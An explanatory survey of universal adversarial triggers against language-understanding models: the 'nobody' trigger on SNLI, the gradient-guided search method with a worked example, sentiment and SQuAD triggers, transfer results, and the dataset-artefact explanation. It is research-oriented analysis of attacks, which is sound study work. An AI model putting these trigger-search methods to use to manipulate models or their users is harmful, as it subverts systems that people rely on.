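# Universal trigger words in language-understanding models, and what they show about reliance on single words

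## Language inference, its datasets and the idea of a trigger

A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that pushes a language-understanding model towards one fixed output when someone adds it to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and gave its best-known example. They put the word "nobody" in front of sentences that followed logically from another sentence, and one model then labelled more than 99% of them as contradictions. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the models' training data, the way the models use words, or the test itself.

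### The task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. A model reads both and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis for each.

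| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise settles neither. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

The labels depend on a convention about what the sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues therefore asked for sentences that describe the same scene, so "contradiction" in their data means roughly "could not be a caption for this photo", which is a looser relation than contradiction in logic.

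NLI became a standard test because it isolates meaning. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that the only difficult part of the task is representing what sentences mean. People may therefore take high scores as evidence that a model understands language. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) proposed a modest condition for any such claim, that the answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. A word that determines the label regardless of the premise violates that condition.

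### The datasets

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs, split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Nearly all the premises are photo captions from an existing collection. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and random guessing is right about a third of the time. Hypotheses average 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and premises 14.1, so one extra word makes up about a tenth of a typical hypothesis.

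For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the writer's. The gold label, which the dataset records as correct, is the one chosen by at least three of the five workers. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority label, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments. Agreement was highest for contradiction and lowest for neutral.

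Williams and colleagues used the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), which has 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" set on the other five. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI. A model that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored about 72% on both the matched and mismatched sets. Poliak and colleagues class both corpora as "elicited" because people wrote the hypotheses on request. This writing task can leave annotation artefacts, which are patterns that predict the label without any inference. Both corpora remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

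The trigger experiments also used two datasets for other tasks. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of film-review sentences rated by how positive they are. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, give its size as 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. Wallace and colleagues used a version with two labels, positive and negative. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. SQuAD has no fixed set of labels, so an attacker tries to make the model give a particular answer. For example, a trigger for "where" questions contains the words "new york" and succeeds if the model returns exactly those words.

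### The models

The experiments cover models designed over roughly a decade, and a weakness in one design may not appear in another.

- **Models on fixed word vectors.** A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and in the widely used GloVe set each word has the same vector in every sentence. Two NLI models of this kind recur. Decomposable Attention, from Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, matches words of the premise with words of the hypothesis, compares the matched pieces and adds up the results. Its basic form ignores word order. The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), performs a similar matching, but only after a recurrent network has read each sentence in both directions, so word order can affect the result.
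- **ELMo-based models.** ELMo supplies vectors that change with the surrounding words. Wallace and colleagues fed them into a Decomposable Attention model, among others.
- **Fine-tuned transformers.** BERT and ELECTRA are networks that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and then train further on a labelled dataset such as SNLI. ELECTRA keeps BERT's architecture and changes the way the first stage works.
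- **Instruction-tuned language models.** These generate text in reply to a request and have no built-in list of labels. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested four, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by adding one unchanging phrase to every request.

### Universal triggers and attacks on one input

An attack on a single input starts from a model $f$, one text $t$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$, the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for extra words $a$ such that $f(a;t)=\tilde{y}$, where the semicolon means that $a$ and $t$ stand side by side. A universal attack looks for one $a$ that serves a whole collection of texts $\mathcal{T}$. Wallace and colleagues write the goal as

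$$\arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(a;t))\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives the target label a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. The best trigger is the phrase with the lowest average loss. Because the loss is averaged, a trigger may fail on some inputs and still count as universal. In the SNLI experiments, the trigger $a$ is one word added to the start of the hypothesis, and the premise is unchanged.

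Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give a clear example of an attack tailored to a single input. The question in one SQuAD example was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. When they added to the paragraph a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean. The added sentence works because it echoes that question, so it would probably have no effect in a paragraph about university admissions.

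The rewriting rules that Ribeiro and colleagues devised in 2018 fall between attacks on a single sentence and universal triggers. A rule such as changing "what" before a noun to "which" applies to many inputs, but only those that contain the pattern. Once someone has found a trigger, by contrast, anyone can paste it into any input without access to the model. Triggers also help with diagnosis, as Wallace and colleagues stress. An attack on one sentence may exploit a quirk of that sentence, whereas a word that works on thousands of unrelated sentences points to a general regularity in how the model maps inputs to labels.

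Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, give an example of the "nobody" trigger. The premise "A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor" entails the hypothesis "a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis changes ELECTRA's label from entailment to contradiction. Verma and Agarwal had searched for their triggers on ESIM, so this is also a case of transfer, in which a trigger works on a model other than the one used to find it. Randomly chosen words had far less effect on entailed pairs in the same experiment, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to the mere presence of an extra word.

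### Over-attention

A natural diagnosis is that the model pays too much attention to "nobody". Over-attention here means that a word sways the prediction more than its meaning in that input warrants. A strong influence is often warranted. For example, one MultiNLI premise begins "someone else noticed it", and its hypothesis is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." All the annotators chose contradiction, and "no one" should strongly influence that prediction. In the street-vendor example, "nobody" isn't connected to the rest of the sentence, and it is far from clear that it should influence the prediction at all.

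Over-attention means that a word has too much influence on a model's prediction. A researcher can measure this influence from outside the model by adding or removing the word and recording how much the label probabilities change. Attention weights, by contrast, are numbers inside certain networks. In Decomposable Attention, they set how strongly each word of one sentence is matched with each word of the other. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the result as a soft alignment in which large weights ideally fall on the words that belong together.

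A large attention weight and reliance on a single word can each occur without the other. One of the baseline models in the MultiNLI paper represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. It has no attention weights, but one word could still dominate its output. In a model that does use attention, a large weight between "nobody" and "woman" might be a sensible match, and the error might arise later, when the network turns the comparison into a label.

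The measurement shows how much a word moved the prediction, but not how much it should have. That depends on the right label for the altered sentence, and people may disagree about the label.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Jia and Liang distinguished two ways a model can respond wrongly to a changed input. One is over-sensitivity, where the model changes its prediction although the right answer has not changed. Their example comes from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to see can change the label. The closest equivalent in language is a paraphrase. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test for NLI that replaces a hypothesis with several logically equivalent rewordings and counts a failure if any of them changes the label. This criterion is strict because adding rewordings can raise the failure rate but never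 lower it.

*Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) tested the small version of ELECTRA by appending the tautology "and false is not true" to every SNLI validation example. The model then correctly labelled only 7% of the entailed pairs.

Current models show over-sensitivity in a less visible form. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell by only 2.1 points. Its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26 points, after a correction for sampling noise, but gains on other questions offset part of the loss. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change. The pseudo-words are not a universal trigger, because they don't push models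 towards a particular answer and the affected questions differ from model to model.

Over-stability is the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its prediction when the right answer has changed or no longer exists. In Jia and Liang's example, a model may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same statement, although both the person and the year differ. An NLI model that ignores word order cannot avoid this error. It must give "a woman makes a purchase from a vendor" and "a vendor makes a purchase from a woman" the same label, although the street-vendor premise entails only one of them.

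The two terms are easy to misapply. In the quarterback example, the model's answer changed while the correct answer stayed the same, which looks like over-sensitivity. But Jia and Liang call it over-stability because, in their view, the model failed to distinguish the added sentence from one that answers the question. Relying heavily on one word can also produce both failures, since the model will switch its label when that word appears and keep its label when everything except that word changes.

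For such tests, Jia and Liang required that a person still judge the recorded answer correct after the change. They checked this with human readers, whose score fell by only 3.4 points when a randomly chosen distractor sentence was added to the paragraph. The sentence "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" less clearly meets this condition. If readers still take it to be entailed, the model's new label shows over-sensitivity. But some might read it as a garbled denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer, and others might say it has no right label.

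### Three views and where they part

On the data view, models learn from datasets such as SNLI to rely on particular words, and a trigger reveals a pattern that the dataset's writers left in their examples. On the learner view, models give single words more weight than their meaning in context warrants, and better data alone would not fix this. On the sceptical view, trigger tests show less than is claimed, because a garbled sentence may have no clear right label and a model's failure on it is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary text.

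Wallace and colleagues offer support for the data view and the learner view at once. Their SNLI triggers closely matched the words that the dataset associates with the target label, but simple word associations could not fully explain their SQuAD triggers. The views part on these questions:

- Does the training data already tie each trigger to its target label, and if it does, is relying on that link a mistake or a sound inference from the evidence?
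- Does the gold label remain correct once the trigger is in the sentence?
- If a model trains further on examples that contain triggers, does it lose the general weakness or only its response to those particular words?
- Do triggers still work on large language models, which learn from far more than one dataset?
- When accuracy survives scrambled, deleted or replaced words, is the model over-stable, or did the remaining words still settle the answer?

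## How universal triggers are found and what they did to models

An attacker could find a one-word trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary. This is impractical for phrases, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words yields 27 trillion three-word sequences. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the model's gradients to guess which words were worth trying, and found their SNLI, sentiment and SQuAD triggers this way.

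### What the search minimises

In an SNLI attack aimed at contradiction, the search looks for the word $a$ with the lowest average loss, which is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(\text{contradiction}\mid P_i,\; a;H_i).$$

Here $P_i$ and $H_i$ are the premise and hypothesis of the $i$-th of $n$ examples, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to contradiction with $a$ in front of the hypothesis. An example adds 3.9 to the sum if that probability is 0.02, but only 0.01 if it is 0.99. The total is small only if the model gives contradiction a high probability on nearly every example. The attacker runs the search on examples whose gold label differs from the target label, such as positive film reviews when the target is "negative".

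The formula does not include the gold label, so a word that really did make every hypothesis false would score as well as one that merely misled the model. Any safeguard against this has to be added separately, for example as a list of forbidden words.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on SNLI's development set and measured the damage on its test set, so a trigger that worked only because of quirks in the development examples would have done badly in the results below. Their search needs examples as well as a model, but *MINIMAL* (2021) describes a way to find triggers without data.

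### How one step works

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change "the" very slightly and see whether the loss falls. The loss does, however, vary smoothly as the numbers in a word's vector change. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ records how fast the loss rises as each of those numbers increases. If $e$ is the vector of the word now in the trigger and $e'$ is the vector of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

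$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}.$$

To compute this, the attacker subtracts the current word's vector from the replacement's, multiplies each difference by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products. If the result is negative, the loss should fall. This first-order estimate uses the slope of the loss at the current word and ignores curvature.

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change single characters. In one example, a classifier rated a news item about Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it choose science and technology with 95% confidence. The method is fast because running the text through the network once, then working backwards to get the gradient, gives an estimate for every possible change. Checking the changes exactly would take a separate run for each, or about 14,000 runs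 for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols.

Wallace and colleagues made the method universal by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. The search for a one-word trigger then goes as follows:

1. Put "the" in front of every example in the batch.
2. Compute the loss for the target label on each example, and average the gradients with respect to the trigger's vector.
3. Score every word in the vocabulary with the first-order estimate.
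4. Put the best-scoring words into the trigger one at a time (40 of them in the SNLI experiments), and compute the real loss on the batch for each.
5. Keep the word with the lowest real loss and repeat from step 2 with a new batch, until the trigger settles.

Real word vectors usually have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to work a step by hand. Suppose the current word has the vector $(0,0)$ and the batch has two examples, with gradients $(-3,0)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their average is $(-2,1)$, so raising the first coordinate should lower the loss and raising the second should increase it. For a candidate at $(1,-1)$, the estimated change in loss is $1\times(-2)+(-1)\times 1=-3$. The table gives the estimates for three candidates. The last column gives the real change if, for illustration, the loss also has a curved part, so that moving to $(x,y)$ changes it by $-2x+y+1.5(x^2+y^2)$.

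| Candidate | Vector | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | (1, 0) | −2 | −0.5 |
| second | (0, 1) | +1 | +2.5 |
| third | (1, −1) | −3 | 0 |

The search tries the third candidate first because it has the lowest estimated loss. Its actual loss is no better than that of the word already there, and the search selects the first candidate instead. Using the estimate alone would have led to a useless swap.

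### Why the estimate can mislead

The estimate assumes that the loss has a constant slope. This is accurate for tiny movements, but replacing one word with another is usually a large movement, so the slope at "the" may be a poor guide to the loss at "nobody". In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that distance is the problem. They looked for tokens that large language models fail to repeat correctly, and used the same kind of estimate to predict how uncertain a model would be about each token. Limiting each step to the 32 tokens nearest the current one gave better results than searching the whole vocabulary, and performance generally fell as they raised that limit.

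The trigger search deals with the problem by computing the real loss for several candidates. According to Wu, Gao and colleagues, *HotFlip*'s word-swapping step considered only one candidate per round. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more of them greatly improved a five-word sentiment trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) uses a similar estimate to plant harmful examples in training data, and it also computes the real loss for 50 candidates at each position.

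This correction cannot recover a good word that a poor estimate kept off the list of candidates, so the search is not guaranteed to find the most damaging trigger. The success rates below come from one search that used fairly little computing power, and a more thorough search could have found more damaging triggers. Wallace and colleagues suspected that larger search settings would improve their results, but they kept the settings small because their computing power was limited.

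### Longer triggers

The best first word taken alone may not belong to the best multi-word trigger. Beam search reduces the risk of missing that trigger by keeping several unfinished phrases at once. Wallace and colleagues kept five in their SQuAD experiments. At each position, from left to right, they tried the 20 best-scoring words in each phrase, computed the real loss for the resulting 100 phrases, and kept the best five.

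Beam search made little or no difference to the classification attacks but a large difference on SQuAD. The words in a SQuAD trigger probably depend on one another more, because together they must make a fixed answer look like the reply to a question.

The search gave similar results whether it started from "the" or from the word nearest the centre of all the word vectors. Several random starts also ended with similar losses, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that many effective triggers exist. "Nobody" is therefore the most famous of many triggers, and a defence that deleted it from every input would not remove the others.

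The attack also takes little computing power. Wallace and colleagues report in the notes to their code that they ran all the experiments on one GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, and that most took a few minutes. The SNLI and sentiment searches can run on a computer without a graphics card.

### What one word did to SNLI models

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention. They then tested the resulting words on the ELMo-based version of Decomposable Attention, which they had not used in the search. Without triggers, the three models' accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 86.8%.

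The table shows the percentage of examples that each model labelled correctly, with no trigger and with a few of the strongest ones.

| Gold label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
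| neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| contradiction | impress | 80.44 | 63.79 | 70.56 |

Each of the five most effective words cut all three models' accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to under 2%. SNLI's test set has roughly 3,300 such pairs, so a score of 0.15% means that about five were still classified correctly. Averaged over the three models, accuracy falls from 89.94% to 0.23% with "nobody" and to 0.55% with "championship". The figure in the paper's abstract matches the average for "championship", though a reader might expect it to be the one for "nobody".

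These scores are far below the roughly one third that random guessing would achieve, because the words steer the model to a particular wrong answer. A word that only confused the model should push accuracy towards chance. In Decomposable Attention, "nobody" raised the share of entailed pairs labelled as contradictions from 1.96% to 99.43%, and "never" raised it to 95.90%. "Championship" instead made the model label 98.40% of the entailed pairs as neutral, and "sad" and "scared" each did so for about 94%.

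The two words have different effects, so the models can't simply be predicting "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains something that has no match in the premise. If they were, "championship" should also have produced contradictions, because few photo captions mention a championship.

Accuracy also fell sharply on neutral pairs, though less completely. The five most effective words lowered ESIM's accuracy by an average of 81 points and the other two models' accuracy by about 64 points each. "Nobody" was again among them, and it made Decomposable Attention label 91.54% of neutral pairs as contradictions, so the same word causes errors on pairs with two different gold labels.

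Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell much less, by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for Decomposable Attention and 19 for the unseen model. Even the most damaging combination, "joyously" on the unseen model, lowered accuracy by less than 25 points. With "joyously" added, Decomposable Attention labelled 29% of the contradictory pairs neutral and almost none entailment. Wallace and colleagues also looked for words that would make the models predict entailment, but these largely failed. They suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, which no fixed word can bring about.

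The uneven damage is evidence that not just any unexpected word at the start of a hypothesis can mislead these models. If it could, accuracy on contradictory pairs should have dropped too. The unevenness also means that a trigger is "universal" only across inputs within a class. "Nobody" works on almost any entailed sentence, but the experiment found no word that could force any label onto any pair.

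### Sentiment and the ban on opinion words

When searching for triggers for film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used a published lexicon to exclude sentiment words. Putting "amazing" in front of a negative review may well make a model call it positive, but this would reveal little about the model because "amazing" does express a positive opinion.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to swap words in reviews. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the right answer, so a sound model should change its label. They therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Under these rules they could fool the model on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger leaves every word of the review in place, which gives the search far more freedom.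 However, the right answer is less certain, because nobody has checked how the added words affect the meaning.

When opinion words were excluded, the search for a three-word trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing it before positive reviews cut a recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, so here too the trigger steered the model towards the target label. On negative reviews, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

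Trigger length mattered more than it had in SNLI. One word brought accuracy on positive reviews down to 46%, and ten words brought it down to 13%. No single permitted word lowered accuracy nearly as much as "nobody" had in SNLI. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the SNLI search had no equivalent ban. It could return "nobody", "never", "nothing" and "none", which are negations and so the most natural words to use when writing a contradiction.

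The ban also can't exclude every word associated with opinion. "Comedy" names a type of film, but reviewers may use it more often in favourable reviews, and a lexicon of opinion words would miss such a pattern. The sentiment result shows that the attack doesn't depend on openly positive or negative words, but the accuracy figures can't establish whether the model had learned something about "comedy" from the reviews.

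ELMo-based models have no fixed list of word vectors to score, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters instead, starting from "aaaa" and allowing only letters, digits and punctuation marks. The resulting four-character string "u^{b" reduced the ELMo model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. Neither these strings nor the word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reads like natural English. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, and later Arockiaraj and colleagues, searched for triggers that read more naturally.

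### The parallel work of Behjati and colleagues

Two groups developed universal attacks on text classifiers at about the same time. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* at a signal-processing conference in May 2019. Wallace and colleagues presented their attack that November and described the earlier paper as parallel work. Moosavi-Dezfooli had already shown a similar effect in image recognition, where one fixed pattern of changes could fool a classifier on most pictures.

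The two searches use the gradient differently. Behjati and colleagues move the trigger's vector a step in the direction the gradient indicates. The result usually falls between words, so they replace it with the vector of the real word whose direction is most similar. In the worked example above, a step of 0.5 against the gradient $(-2,1)$ leads from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-0.5)$, and the third candidate, at $(1,-1)$, is closest in direction. Their procedure would choose that word without testing it on the real loss, and so would make the useless swap. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method and found that it also reached good triggers, but more slowly than their own.

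Behjati and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort news items into world, business, sports, and science and technology. In their main experiments, they counted any wrong label as a success. Putting the single word "abandonware" at the start of every item cut the accuracy of a left-to-right recurrent network from 93.4% to 49.7%. Two words, "stellarators" and "non-OS", cut it to 30%, and longer triggers cut it to about 25%. Because the four categories are equally common, a model that gives every item the same label would also score 25%. That label was science and technology in each case.

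The drop in accuracy came overwhelmingly from the choice of words. Adding five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, whereas adding five words found by the search reduced it to 25.8%.

One-word triggers were less reliable across designs. With one adversarial word at the start, a network that reads in both directions still scored 89.1%, and a network that averages its states over the whole text scored 87.9%. With three words, both fell below 29%. Position also mattered in the left-to-right network, where accuracy was 49.7% with one word at the start, 92% with one in the middle and 88.7% with one at the end. With five words, position made little difference, and accuracy was between 25.8% and 29%.

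A word's influence therefore depends on the network's design and the word's position, as well as on its links with a label. These results suggest that early input affects how the network processes what follows, and they don't fit a model that adds up a fixed weight for each word. In the SNLI experiments the trigger always came first, so they don't measure how much of the effect of "nobody" depended on its position.

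Some target labels were easier to produce than others. When Behjati and colleagues targeted science and technology, one word lowered accuracy to 55.7%. When they targeted any of the other three categories, one word left accuracy at 79% or above. They suggest that science news contains many technical words that rarely occur elsewhere, so one of them is enough to change the model's prediction. Sports was the hardest target, with accuracy still at 38% after ten words.

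### What longer triggers did to question answering

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues fixed a false answer for each type of question and used the search to choose the words around it. The answers were "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where" and a violent phrase for "why". They put the whole trigger in front of the paragraph. The loss was the sum of one term for the answer's start position and one for its end position.

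The researchers targeted BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model they picked for its simplicity. They found the triggers with 2,000 held-out training examples and tested them on SQuAD's development set. The third column of the table below gives the success rate when only the false answer is added before the paragraph. The last column gives the success rate when the answer in a trigger is replaced but the words around it are kept, for example when "donald trump" becomes "jeff dean" or "new york" becomes "los angeles".

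| Question type | Questions tested | False answer alone (%) | Full trigger (%) | Trigger with a new false answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 40.8 |
| when | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 49.2 |

A rate of 48% is well below that of "nobody" on SNLI, but the SQuAD task is harder. The trigger has to make the model pick one exact phrase from a paragraph of possible answers, rather than shift its choice among three labels.

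The third column is the right baseline for judging the triggers. A bare date at the top of a paragraph made BiDAF give the false answer to more than a quarter of the "when" questions, and the words around the date added only 15 percentage points. For "why" questions, the surrounding words raised the rate from 0.6% to 31.6%. The "why" trigger puts "why how ; known because :" before the false answer, and "because" is a plausible signal that a reason follows.

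The words around the answer in a trigger also still worked when the answer changed, and for "why" questions the new answer worked better than the old one. These words seem to mark the text next to them as an answer of the right type. This makes the attack more flexible than an SNLI trigger, because an attacker with one working "where" trigger can insert a different city without a new search.

A SQuAD trigger is universal across paragraphs and questions of its type, but its success can depend on its position in the text. Wallace and colleagues moved a second set of triggers, found with two BiDAF models, from the start of the paragraph to the end. The success rate for "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%, even though the search had optimized the trigger for the start. The rate fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who" questions and from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" questions.

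### Transfer to other models

The SNLI triggers transferred almost perfectly to an ELMo-based model that wasn't used in the search. That model lost more accuracy on entailed and contradictory pairs than either of the models used to find the triggers, though ESIM lost the most on neutral pairs. An attacker could therefore find "nobody" with an old, freely available model and use it on a stronger one. But the ELMo-based model was a version of Decomposable Attention, one of the models used in the search, so the result is weaker evidence about models with quite different designs.

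Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers more widely on SQuAD, trying them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo vectors and one that builds its word representations partly from characters. They also repeated the search with two BiDAF models that differed only in their random starting values, hoping the resulting triggers would depend less on the quirks of one model. Each cell of the table gives the success rates, in order, for the false answer alone, the trigger found with one model, and the trigger found with two.

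| Question type | QANet (%) | BiDAF with ELMo (%) | BiDAF with characters (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| why | 3.2 / 14.2 / 14.2 | 12.9 / 49.7 / 49.7 | 0.0 / 20.6 / 20.6 |
| who | 14.5 / 21.9 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 4.2 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 15.4 / 33.5 |
| when | 19.2 / 20.8 / 25.1 | 26.5 / 31.4 / 24.8 | 7.7 / 18.0 / 18.4 |
| where | 5.4 / 9.4 / 14.4 | 0.6 / 5.9 / 30.7 | 0.2 / 9.4 / 8.4 |

Triggers transferred between models, but unevenly. The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo model than on the model that produced it, while the "who" trigger barely worked on the ELMo model. For "when" questions on the ELMo model, the false answer alone, a bare date, succeeded 26.5% of the time and the two-model trigger 24.8%, so the words from the search contributed nothing there. The clearest gain was for "where" questions on the same model, where the success rate rose from 0.6% to 30.7%.

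Searching with two models helped in seven of the nine comparisons for "who", "when" and "where" questions. For "why" questions, both searches returned the same trigger. On the original BiDAF model, however, the success rate for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 34.4%. One would expect this pattern if part of a trigger exploits something models share and another part exploits details of a single network.

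Deleting any word from a trigger weakened it on the BiDAF model used in the search, but some deletions made it stronger on the ELMo model. The best shortened "why" trigger raised the success rate on the ELMo model from 49.7% to 72.9%, and the best shortened "where" trigger reached 51.3%. The 72.9% figure is the source of the abstract's claim that a trigger controls 72% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues chose which words to delete by checking the results on the ELMo model itself, so this figure doesn't measure pure transfer. An attacker with no access to that model would have had a success rate nearer 50%.

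Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in each transfer test had trained on the same dataset. The success of "nobody" on an unseen SNLI model is therefore equally likely whether the cause lies in the data or in the learner, and telling the two apart requires examining the training data.

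## The view that the dataset taught the models which words to trust

According to the data view, the SNLI triggers transferred between models because the models all trained on the same sentence pairs. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI used "nobody" almost only in sentences that had to be false, so any model trained on SNLI can learn that the word signals contradiction. A trigger search then finds the words with the strongest signals. Supporting this view requires evidence that SNLI contains such signals and that the triggers carry them.

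### How the writing task leaves artefacts

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the signals to the workers' task. To write a true, a possible and a false sentence quickly, people probably fall back on a few tricks. Several of these appear in the set of SNLI examples with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

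- The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The writer dropped the sexes and replaced exact numbers with a looser one.
- The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The writer added a purpose that the caption can't confirm.
- The contradictory hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The writer put in a negation.

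In the dataset, entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words. Writers seem to have replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses contain plausible but unconfirmed details, such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", and reasons that start with "because".

For contradictions, workers used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or they described something that could not be happening at the same time. "Sleeping" rules out almost any activity, and "naked" rules out any description of clothing. Cats are common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Poliak and colleagues listed ten words that strongly indicate contradiction. Three are about sleep, and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") mean that someone or something is absent. The researchers point out that the task gave workers no reason to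 look for less obvious falsehoods.

The instructions may have made this worse. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers an example about two dogs in a field. Its entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence contains "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment in SNLI, and added purposes are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, in which case a different example would have left different artefacts.

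Some artefacts involve sentence length and word overlap rather than particular words. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Writers also seem to have made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

A more recent count, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), found a similar pattern. Every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" or "nobody has" is a contradiction, while phrases about intentions, such as "waiting for" and "practicing for", tend to appear in neutral hypotheses. In one of its examples, the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption, which describes a boy in a large pool. As Gururangan and colleagues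 stress, artefacts don't make any single example wrong. The problem is the mix of examples, because writers rarely used "nobody" in a sentence that was true.

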